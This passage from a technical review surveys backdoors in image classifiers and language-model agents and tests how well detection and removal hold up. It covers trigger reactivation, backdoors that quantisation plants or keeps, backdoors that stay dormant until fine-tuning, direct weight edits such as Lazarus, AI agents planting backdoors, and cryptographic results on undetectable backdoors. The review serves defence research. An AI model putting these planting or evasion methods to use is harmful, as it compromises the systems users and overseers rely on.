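where W₀ holds the backdoored weights and W₁ the washed ones. With the established washes, ASR had already climbed past 20% on the part of the path where t is below 0.5. With exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Min and colleagues conclude that most washes stop as soon as ASR is low, at a point that is still too close to the backdoored weights. Wei and colleagues had reached a similar view of plain fine-tuning when they developed D3.

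Distance along this path does not exactly measure how much of the backdoor is left, though. Take the original toy model, where the trigger adds v to a score that would otherwise be −5. If v starts at 10 and washing reduces it to zero, the mixture reaches the decision boundary at t = 0.5. For the backdoor to stay inactive until t = 0.2, washing has to lower v to −15, so that the trigger counts heavily against the target class. Exact purification may therefore last because it trains the model to resist the trigger, not only because it erases more.

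Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to get the same margin without the real trigger. The defender uses BTI-DBF to make approximate triggered images, gives them their correct labels and adds ordinary clean images. Training then minimises the average of

ℓ(f(x; W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖), y).

At each step, the defender moves a distance ρ from the current weights W back towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there and applies it to W. In the toy model, ordinary training on triggered images barely lowers v once it is below 5. With ρ = 2, the gradient is computed at v + 2, so training keeps lowering v until it is below 3.

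In the setting of the table, PAM kept the average ASR after relearning at 4.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average after relearning was 7.5%, and accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 for the patch and clean-label attacks and 0.5 for the other two, which a real defender could not do without knowing which attack was used. They suggest raising ρ as long as clean accuracy stays above a chosen level, and report that results change little once ρ exceeds 0.3. PAM also needs a trigger search that gets reasonably close to the real trigger, and its developers have tested it only on image classifiers.

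### Measuring what remains

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for residual backdoors in the activations. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, showed triggered images to the backdoored, washed and clean models, and compared the activations at those neurons. If S is the similarity between two models' activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

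[S(washed, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − S(clean, backdoored)].

A clean model scores 0 and the untouched backdoored model scores 1. If the clean model's similarity is 0.4 and the washed model's is 0.85, the coefficient is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75.

The coefficient stayed high in many models whose ASR was close to zero. It was highest for FST and lower for I-BAU, FT-SAM and Shared Adversarial Unlearning, which all train against a worst-case disturbance. This agrees with the account above, since FST replaces the final layer and could preserve much of the earlier layers' response to the trigger.

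The measure probably overstates how much of the backdoor remains. A washed model keeps most of the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model comes from a separate training run, so the washed model would resemble the backdoored model more closely even if the backdoor were gone. An exactly purified model would be a better reference point for zero. The calculation also requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model, so only researchers can use it.

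Zhu and colleagues then tried to make the backdoors work again without changing the washed models. They looked for a small adjustment to the trigger, the same for every image, that changed no pixel by more than about 13 of 255 brightness levels. They tested one attacker who can read the model's weights and another who can only submit images and see the scores. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

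| Wash | ASR, original trigger | ASR, adjusted trigger, weights known | ASR, adjusted trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

Much of this success does not depend on a backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on clean CIFAR-10 models, it succeeded 85.0% of the time when the attacker knew the weights and 57.0% when the attacker could only query the model, compared with 93.9% and 59.9% for washed models. The evidence for a residual backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack with known weights succeeded on 71.0% of images in washed models and 39.8% in clean ones. For most of the attacks, models with a higher backdoor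 existence coefficient were also easier to reactivate.

Min and colleagues' version of this experiment separates the two effects better. They added a faint pattern to triggered images and penalised patterns that also fooled an exactly purified model. ASR rose by 66 percentage points on average across five washes, but hardly at all in clean models. Making the patterns requires a retrained copy of the washed model, which an attacker may not have. Patterns made for one wash reached an average ASR of 32% on models washed by a different method.

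Adding random noise to every input protects poorly. When Zhu and colleagues added enough noise to lower accuracy to 67–70%, the adjusted triggers still worked 57–75% of the time on four of the washes.

### Compressing the model afterwards

Defenders usually wash and test a model at full precision, but users often run a compressed version. Quantisation, the most common form of compression, rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels:

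Q(w) = s · round(w/s), with s = (largest |w|)/(2^(b−1) − 1),

where b is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 1.27, 8-bit levels are 0.01 apart and a weight of 0.304 becomes 0.30. With 4 bits, the levels are about 0.18 apart and the same weight becomes 0.36.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, used five defences only as detectors, on two image classifiers with a patch backdoor. At full precision, the defences flagged a backdoor in two of ten tests. After quantization to 8 bits, they flagged none, while the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 99% and clean accuracy did not change. At 4 bits, ASR was still 91% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on traffic signs.

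Neural Cleanse raised both alarms at full precision. The other four defences had already failed, so the study is evidence about only one method. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a mask of size 215.6 for the target class, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, every class had a mask of size exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding creates flat regions where gradients give the search no direction. Identical results for all ten classes look like a search that failed to run properly, which a defender could avoid by searching the full-precision model. Pandey and Ye mainly recommend running defences before compression, then testing the exact version that will be used.

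Quantisation is also an unreliable way to remove backdoors. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested it on vision-language models in which AI agents had planted backdoors by editing the weights. In one text-reading model, the backdoor still had an ASR of 96% after quantisation to 4 bits. Where quantisation did stop a backdoor, it also ruined the model. For example, one content filter classified every input as safe.

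Washing at full precision gives no protection if the attacker does the compression. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) showed that compression alone can plant a backdoor, with an ASR of nearly 100% even at 8 bits. It also notes that most defences expect ordinary decimal weights and do not apply directly to a model stored as integers. A user who downloads only the compressed file may therefore have few washing methods available. Users can avoid this particular attack by compressing a washed model themselves.

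### New triggers

A defence can also fail because its designers never considered the attack. The trigger may be new, the attacker may have planted the backdoor in a new way, or the model may be a type the designers did not test. Testing a defence in one of these cases gives little evidence of how it will perform in the others.

Washes have generalised best to new triggers. The table gives the ASR of the original triggers in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models after washing; it was at least 93.8% before.

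| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Neural Attention Distillation | I-BAU | FT-SAM | Shared Adversarial Unlearning | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 47.6% | 26.8% | 12.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Input-aware | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.1% | 75.5% | 12.0% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| SSBA | 97.1% | 70.8% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
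| Trojan | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| WaNet | 98.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Neural Cleanse looks for small patches. It didn't change the ASR for four of the seven triggers, presumably because it found no suspicious class and left the model as it was. The three methods on the right make weaker assumptions about the trigger and brought nearly every ASR below 10%.

However, all seven attacks were public before those three methods appeared, so their developers could test against the same or very similar triggers. Neural Cleanse is the only one of the six methods tested on several triggers invented after it. Of these, it missed WaNet but handled Input-aware. It also missed the blended trigger, which is older than Neural Cleanse. A fair test of generalisation would use triggers invented after the method was fixed.

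### New ways of planting

#### Backdoors that outlast later training

Zhao and colleagues attribute the fading of many language-model backdoors to a narrow basin, and they built an adaptive attack, BAD-BOOM, that produces a wider one. They report that the backdoor kept a high ASR through clean fine-tuning on sentiment analysis, mathematics and general instructions, and that the models remained competitive on ordinary tasks. The triggers were a fixed sentence, the word "DEPLOYMENT" and discussion of Joe Biden, and the planted behaviour was either an insult or a refusal.

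Zhao and colleagues used models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning for a new task, which is a much weaker test than a wash designed to remove backdoors. The earlier results on image classifiers give some reason for hope, because a backdoor in a flat region mostly survived FT-SAM but not D3. Nobody has shown that the same holds for BAD-BOOM.

A backdoor may also be more likely to survive fine-tuning that preserves what the model already knows. The backdoor in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* kept an ASR of 99% to 100% through defensive fine-tuning and training on new tasks. But when the researchers trained all of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights on new tasks, without clean examples of the original task, ASR fell to 67% and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%.

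*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked backdoors in language-model agents through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Most of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) came during fine-tuning, and some attacks still worked after reinforcement learning. A developer who builds an agent on a downloaded model therefore can't rely on the usual training stages to remove a backdoor.

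#### Backdoors that stay dormant until the user adapts the model

Some backdoors are inactive in the model that the defender receives. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies visual prompt learning, where a user adapts a large image classifier to a new task by learning a border to put around each picture, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. The backdoor works only when both the learned border and the trigger are present. On the original task, adding the trigger to images produced the target class 0.1% of the time, the same as for a clean model. When the images also had a learned border, ASR was 98.7% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

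Yang and colleagues tested the six adapted models with three detectors. Neural Cleanse gave every model an anomaly index between 1.0 and 1.5, below its cut-off of 2. ABS, which stimulates neurons to look for triggers, also classified all six as clean. MNTD, a classifier trained on other backdoored models, detected the backdoor in the two models of one architecture almost every time but mostly missed it in the other four.

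They also tried three washes on the underlying classifiers. Neural Attention Distillation left the ResNet-50 with an attack success rate of 99.1% and reduced its accuracy on the new task from 91.0% to 81.7%. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor from a ResNet-18 and reduced accuracy to 13.9%.

Channel Lipschitz Pruning inspects only the weights, so it doesn't need the backdoor to be active, and it did remove the backdoor. But accuracy on the new task fell from 77.5% to 52.1%, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure. That seems too harsh, because the attacker had trained the ResNet-18 on images from the new task, which made it unusually good at that task. A clean ResNet-18 with a learned border reached only 54.1%, so at least on this task, pruning left the user about two points worse off than a clean model would have.

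*Dormant Backdoor* (2026) describes a related attack in which the user's own fine-tuning gradually activates the backdoor. The backdoor persisted across several fine-tuning techniques and detection schemes. A defender who measures ASR before fine-tuning would find no backdoor to remove.

#### Backdoors that stay dormant until compression

Other backdoors become active when the user quantises or prunes the model. Washes that work by provoking the backdoor have the same difficulty with these, because the backdoor does not respond at full precision. Yang notes that traditional defences struggle with these attacks and proposes a defence called Logit-Margin Repulsion. Logits are a classifier's raw scores for each class, and a margin is the gap between two of them. Pandey and Ye cite another defence, EFRAP, which Li and others designed specifically for backdoors that depend on quantisation.

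A defender can also compress the suspect model with the intended scheme before testing it. This would expose a backdoor that this compression activates, provided the test can find it. The result would not cover other schemes, so a later user who compresses the model differently would have to test again.

#### Direct edits to the weights

Attackers can also skip training. Hong and others showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a handcrafted backdoor in an image classifier by changing its weights directly, without poisoned data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, extend the idea to language-model agents with an attack called Lazarus. They edited seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a computer terminal, and the edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those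 without it.

The edit would be hard to notice in use. A 27-billion-parameter model with a similar edit completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, and its scores on competition mathematics fell only slightly. Plain fine-tuning on clean data should do little to such a backdoor, because the edited neurons barely activate on ordinary inputs and so get almost no gradient, like v in the toy model. Fine-pruning is a more natural choice, since it removes neurons that clean data does not activate. Zeng and colleagues note this connection but caution that it does not show that any particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor. In a large model, a small clean set also leaves many useful neurons inactive, and pruning them all could remove rare abilities.

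Their own defences detect the edit instead of removing it. One measures how unusual the weights of individual neurons are, and needs no clean copy for comparison. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. At these rates, if one downloaded model in a hundred had such an edit, only about 9% of the flagged models would be backdoored. The test may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because all the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the detector had trained on other variants of them.

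Zeng and colleagues also had two AI systems inspect each model. GPT-6 Astra recognised 73% of the edited models but reached no decision on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 93% of the clean models to be clean, but also 41% of the edited ones.

An AI coding agent discovered the weakness behind Lazarus, and AI agents also planted the backdoors in *TrojanMaxxing*. If agents can find new ways of editing weights this easily, defenders should expect attacks outside the standard benchmarks to become more common.

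### New types of model

Defenders have often had to redesign a washing method to use it on another type of model. The TrojAI programme found that methods transferred poorly between domains. When a method from image classification was tried on a search agent's retriever, it removed only the backdoor that the defender had planted.

Peng, Yang and colleagues observe in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* that most washes need labelled data or a particular training procedure, which makes them hard to use outside supervised learning. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions and has no fixed set of classes during training. Peng and colleagues propose a wash, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, that is meant to work outside supervised learning as well.

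In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CLIP, adjusted triggers succeeded far more often than the original ones after backdoor removal. Across four attacks, fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs left an average attack success rate of 56.8%, and CleanCLIP, a method designed for this kind of model, left 26.8%. Adjusting the triggers raised these rates to 92.1% and 80.5%, respectively.

New architectures can also add places to plant a backdoor. Since August 2026, some large open-weight language models have included a gated memory, a separate store of learned values that the model looks up and mixes into its activations. *BadEngram* (2026) placed a backdoor in this memory and left all other weights unchanged. The attack worked in a controlled test and in a large released model. A wash that prunes MLP channels or disables attention heads would target the wrong weights, as would an adapter-based method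 that doesn't modify the memory. Fine-tuning could still alter the backdoored entries, but only if the defender trains the memory's weights and the clean data makes the model look up those entries.

### Comparing weights and checking their origin

Comparing a suspect model with the original release can reveal tampering without triggering the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs do this routinely. Fine-tuning and quantisation usually change many weights slightly, while an edit like Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. If an uploader claims to have changed nothing, any difference is suspicious.

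The comparison can make washing simple, because a defender who finds seven altered neurons can copy back their original weights and remove the edit completely. If the rest of the model was legitimately fine-tuned, restoring these neurons should have little effect on its performance, since they hardly mattered before the attack.

Backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning are harder to pick out because the attacker's changes are mixed with ordinary ones, but they may still be readable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovers the trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned language model. The whole procedure was written down first, then run unchanged on trigger designs invented afterwards and on two other architectures. The true trigger ranked first in all fourteen runs on ordinary backdoors. The test was not completely blind, because experience with the other architectures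 had influenced two parts of the procedure. Results were less clear-cut when the attacker tried to camouflage the trigger.

Recovering the trigger is valuable because it allows exact purification, the only established treatment that withstood relearning in Min and colleagues' tests.

None of this helps if the original release is itself compromised or if the defender can't be sure which file is the original. Signed provenance records deal with the second problem. The developer signs a record of the model's origin and later modifications, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the file has not changed since. Zeng and colleagues mention two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA, the latter originally designed to authenticate photographs and other media. Checking the signature would reveal the change if a stranger edited seven neurons and uploaded the result under the developer's name,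 but not if an employee made the same edit before the developer signed the file, or if the backdoor came from poisoned web text during pretraining.

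## What theory says can and cannot be removed

Experiments on washing cover only the attacks that researchers tried. Cryptographers have proved more general results about certain kinds of model and task. Some concern backdoors that no practical test can find, and others show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a slight change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested.

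In their definition, an honest training procedure returns a classifier h with labels +1 and −1. The attacker's procedure returns a classifier h̃ and a key, which turns any input x into a nearby input x′ with

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model.

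Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on the tester's access. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights and the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a white-box tester can also run every black-box test.

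The black-box result applies to any model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In essence, the attacker adds a component that treats the low-order digits of the input as a signature on the rest, and flips the answer if the signature is valid. A tester who found an input on which the original and backdoored models differ would have forged a signature. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

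A defender with the weights might notice the signature checker and cut it out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this backdoor can persist under gradient descent, as v does in the toy model, so fine-tuning would not help.

The white-box result covers only two simple kinds of model. One is Random Fourier Features, which passes the input through many random waves and trains a linear classifier on the results. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

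The first of these backdoors gives its owner little power because, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn observed, someone without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

### A theorem about deep networks

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions:

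- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix with m rows, where m is smaller than n. Its entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that there are limits on how much they can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

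The theorem states that every efficient training algorithm for such networks has an efficient backdoored version, which outputs a network and a secret vector z, such that:

1. the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks, with all their weights in view, is Õ(√(m/n)); and
2. under standard cryptographic assumptions, the strength of the backdoor is at least Ω̃(2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β)).

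Here β is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio of the most they stretch any distance to the least. The tildes hide logarithmic factors. The formal version also requires m to grow at least as fast as some power of n, but more slowly than n.

Total variation distance is the largest possible gap between how often a test flags backdoored networks and how often it flags honest ones. If n is 10,000 times m, √(m/n) is 0.01, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, even a test with unlimited computing power would flag backdoored networks at most one percentage point more often than honest ones.

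Strength measures how much z helps its holder find collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost the same output. The holder can make a collision from any input x by adding z to it. Strength is the smallest output gap that an efficient attacker without z can achieve for any pair of different inputs, divided by the largest output gap between x and x + z. A value above 1 means that z gives its holder an advantage.

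To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks z as a random string of +1s and −1s and draws each row of the first layer so that its dot product with z is close to zero. For example, if z = (1, −1, 1, −1), the row (0.5, 0.9, −0.3, −0.7) gives 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0. Adding z to an input therefore barely changes what the first layer passes to the later layers.

This attacker can change an input while keeping its output the same, but cannot choose a new output, so the backdoor is weaker than most that washing research deals with. Ordinary image classifiers also fail the conditions, because their first layer is trained and their later layers reduce many features to a few class scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the attack on a network that produces embeddings of clothing pictures, with n = 784 and m = 256. At that size the theorem guarantees little. Ignoring the hidden factors,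 √(m/n) is 0.57, and 2^(n/m) is about 8, far below √(nm) = 448.

In separate tests of a single layer with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, z gave outputs 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best that three search algorithms found. The statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors this strong. Efficient tests may still be unable to find them, but nobody has proved this.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

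These attackers control the training randomness or the model itself. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot hide a trigger rule in the same way.

Let V(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If training on some number of labelled examples produces a backdoor that follows V with few errors, then the training procedure efficiently learns V from that many examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and expect to learn V about as accurately. If V is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

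Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when recovering the rule required solving a hard lattice problem.

A copy of V could help a defender build the triggered examples that exact purification needs. But the defender first needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are usually missing. The proof also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and it does not apply to handcrafted backdoors.

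### Removal without detection

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether it is there, much as people wash germs off their hands without seeing them. (The comparison comes from Or Zamir, one of the researchers behind the 2022 result.)

The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues may be an example, because it depends on very precise cancellation. Suppose the defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight in the first layer. The layer's ordinary outputs change by about 1%, but the noise does not cancel against z. By a rough calculation, the noise would cut the advantage in the single-layer tests from hundreds of millions to less than three. Bogdanov and colleagues did not test this defence.

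Noise does not work against every such attack. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern classifiers that is conjectured, though not proved, to be white-box undetectable. The backdoor amplifies directions already in the network. Adding noise to the weights, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse did not stop it unless they also made the model unusable.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that removal works for certain tasks, whatever the attacker did. They build on self-correction, a technique from the 1980s for getting correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong.

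In the simplest case, the inputs are strings of bits, and addition works bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. The correct answer is a linear function ℓ, which adds up a fixed selection of the bits, so that ℓ(x + r) = ℓ(x) + ℓ(r). The suspect function f agrees with ℓ on 99% of all strings, and the attacker chose the other 1%. To answer x, the defender draws a uniformly random string r and computes

f(x + r) − f(r).

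The string r is uniformly random, so f(r) is wrong with probability at most 1%. For any fixed x, x + r is also uniformly random, so f(x + r) is wrong with probability at most 1% too. Both are therefore right at least 98% of the time, and then f(x + r) − f(r) = ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r) = ℓ(x). This holds for every x, including inputs that contain the trigger.

For example, let the strings have seven bits and let ℓ add the first and third. The correct answer for x = 1011000 is 1 + 1 = 0, but the attacker has changed f(x) to 1 and left the other 127 answers alone. If r is 0110101, then x + r is 1101101. The function gives 1 for both r and x + r, so the method returns 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct. The method fails only if r is 0000000 or x, which has a probability of 2/128, or about 1.6%.

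Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer still. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time with three answers and about 0.008% with five.

The attacker gains nothing from controlling f(x), because the defender almost never queries f at x. However, the procedure doesn't change f, so anyone who uses f without it is still exposed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this procedure local mitigation. Their global mitigation produces a new function and is closer to washing.

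### Which tasks the proofs cover

The random shift does not carry over directly to ordinary numbers. If the inputs fill a bounded region, x + r may fall outside it, and even when x + r stays inside, it is not uniformly distributed over the region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points on a line with x, each individually uniform over the region. They fit a straight line through the answers at those points, extend it to x, repeat this many times and take the median of the results. For a polynomial of degree d, they use d + 1 points.

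The table gives the main results for n inputs, where δ is the permitted error in the final answer.

| Correct answers are close to | Defender gets | Clean labelled examples | Accuracy required of the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One answer at a time | None | Within δ/20n on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree d | One answer at a time | None | Within δ/O(nd²)^d on most inputs |
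| A Fourier-heavy function | A whole new model | Some | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² |

Extending the line magnifies errors. With 1,000 input variables, the suspect linear model's error on most inputs must be at most 1/20,000 of the error the defender will accept in the final answer. If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, a refined method reduces the magnification from n to n^(9/10), ignoring constant factors, where n is the number of input variables.

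Fourier-heavy functions take strings of +1s and −1s as inputs. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of their entries, and it is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. Under the accuracy condition in the table, the attacker can shift each weight by at most τ/3. Weights that should be zero therefore stay at most τ/3 in size and the others at least 2τ/3, so the defender can tell them apart by querying the suspect model. The defender then discards the suspect model's values for the large weights and estimates new ones from clean examples. Except with negligible probability, the attacker has no influence on the result.

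This covers shallow decision trees, for which removal can be much faster than learning from random examples, according to a common conjecture. But the suspect model must be extremely accurate. For trees of depth 6 on 64-bit inputs, τ is 2/64, and the theorem for yes-or-no answers allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or about 7 in a million.

These results may fail to apply to trained networks for other reasons too. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs, or good answers to questions, are close to any of these functions. The proofs also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed. A uniformly random image looks like static, and we can't infer how a classifier will label static from its accuracy on real photographs.

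### Recognising triggered inputs

A defender might instead try to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. In the paper's game, the attacker starts with an honest function from a known class and receives a randomly drawn input as the trigger. The attacker then changes the function's answer on the trigger while keeping it the same on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

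One defence is to label random inputs with the suspect function and fit a new function from the same class to them, much like distilling a model into a new student. If ε is one in a million, the chance that 10,000 inputs include an altered answer is at most 1%. Since the trigger is also a random input, the new function will probably give the unaltered answer on it, which will differ from the suspect function's answer.

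This works whenever the class is easy enough to learn. Defence is exactly as hard as learning when computing power is unlimited. When computing power is limited, defence can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes that contain obfuscated programs, which are scrambled so that reading their code does not help explain what they do. Large neural networks can represent such programs, but ordinary training may never produce one. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an existing method of building backdoors through obfuscation as far from practical.

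The assumption of a random trigger also matters, because real attackers choose their triggers and can choose unusual ones, such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. On an unusual input, the new function could disagree with the suspect one for reasons other than a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input, but not the task.

### Certified mitigation

Certified mitigation aims to guarantee that no trigger within stated limits can change a model's answer. Reese and colleagues contrast it with most existing methods, which rely on rules of thumb that an adaptive attack can easily break. Their example of certified mitigation is randomised smoothing, which only the party training the model can use because it adds noise during training.

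A defender with a finished model can instead use smoothing, which adds noise to copies of each input and combines the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that changes the input more. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that smoothing needs the model to be right on most inputs near the input x. An attacker targeting x can corrupt the model's answers on all of those inputs without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. Self-correction avoids this problem because its queries are spread over all possible inputs.

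Reese and colleagues call for methods with reliable guarantees that do not depend on assumptions about the domain. Such guarantees are probably impossible for a defender who can only query the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that without assumptions about the task and its inputs, this defender can't in general do better than learning a new model from random examples. They leave open whether access to the weights would help.

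### Natural trojans

Even a model that nobody attacked can contain natural trojans, which are learned shortcuts that an adversary can exploit. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies facilities in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the classifier may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An adversary could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

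They propose measuring such a weakness by how much a feature raises the error rate when the true class stays the same:

P(error | base, soccer field) − P(error | base, no soccer field).

If the classifier misclassifies 45% of bases with a field and 5% of those without, the score is 0.40. A model's overall score would be the largest such difference across all features and classes. The calculation assumes that the features are independent of one another and of the true class, which may not hold for real photographs.

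The TrojAI testers also searched for natural trojans in clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised small patches, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, to change the prediction. They set aside patches whose effect resembled that of a planted trigger, since the search sometimes rediscovered the real backdoor. None of the remaining small patches had an attack success rate above 80%, and their success rates were similar in clean and backdoored models. Planted triggers worked almost every time. Patches of random noise or unfamiliar signs rarely worked at this size, so the content of the patch mattered.

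The testers concluded that natural trojans were weaker than planted ones and did not seem to have distorted the programme's scores. They also found that clean models wrongly flagged by most detectors had often received more adversarial training than other clean models. This pattern did not hold in every round, and the testers did not establish a cause.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* makes the stronger claim that all trained networks contain directions an attacker can use as a backdoor, so the attacker only has to find one. If that is right, washing cannot produce a model without exploitable weaknesses.

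Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the washed model to be essentially the same as one from a trustworthy process that never involved the suspect model, such as honest training. A defender can sometimes meet this standard. A washed classifier that still misclassifies a base with a soccer field as a school can count as clean, because an honestly trained one might make the same mistake. To correct the mistake, the defender would need something that honest training did not provide, such as more photographs of bases with soccer fields.
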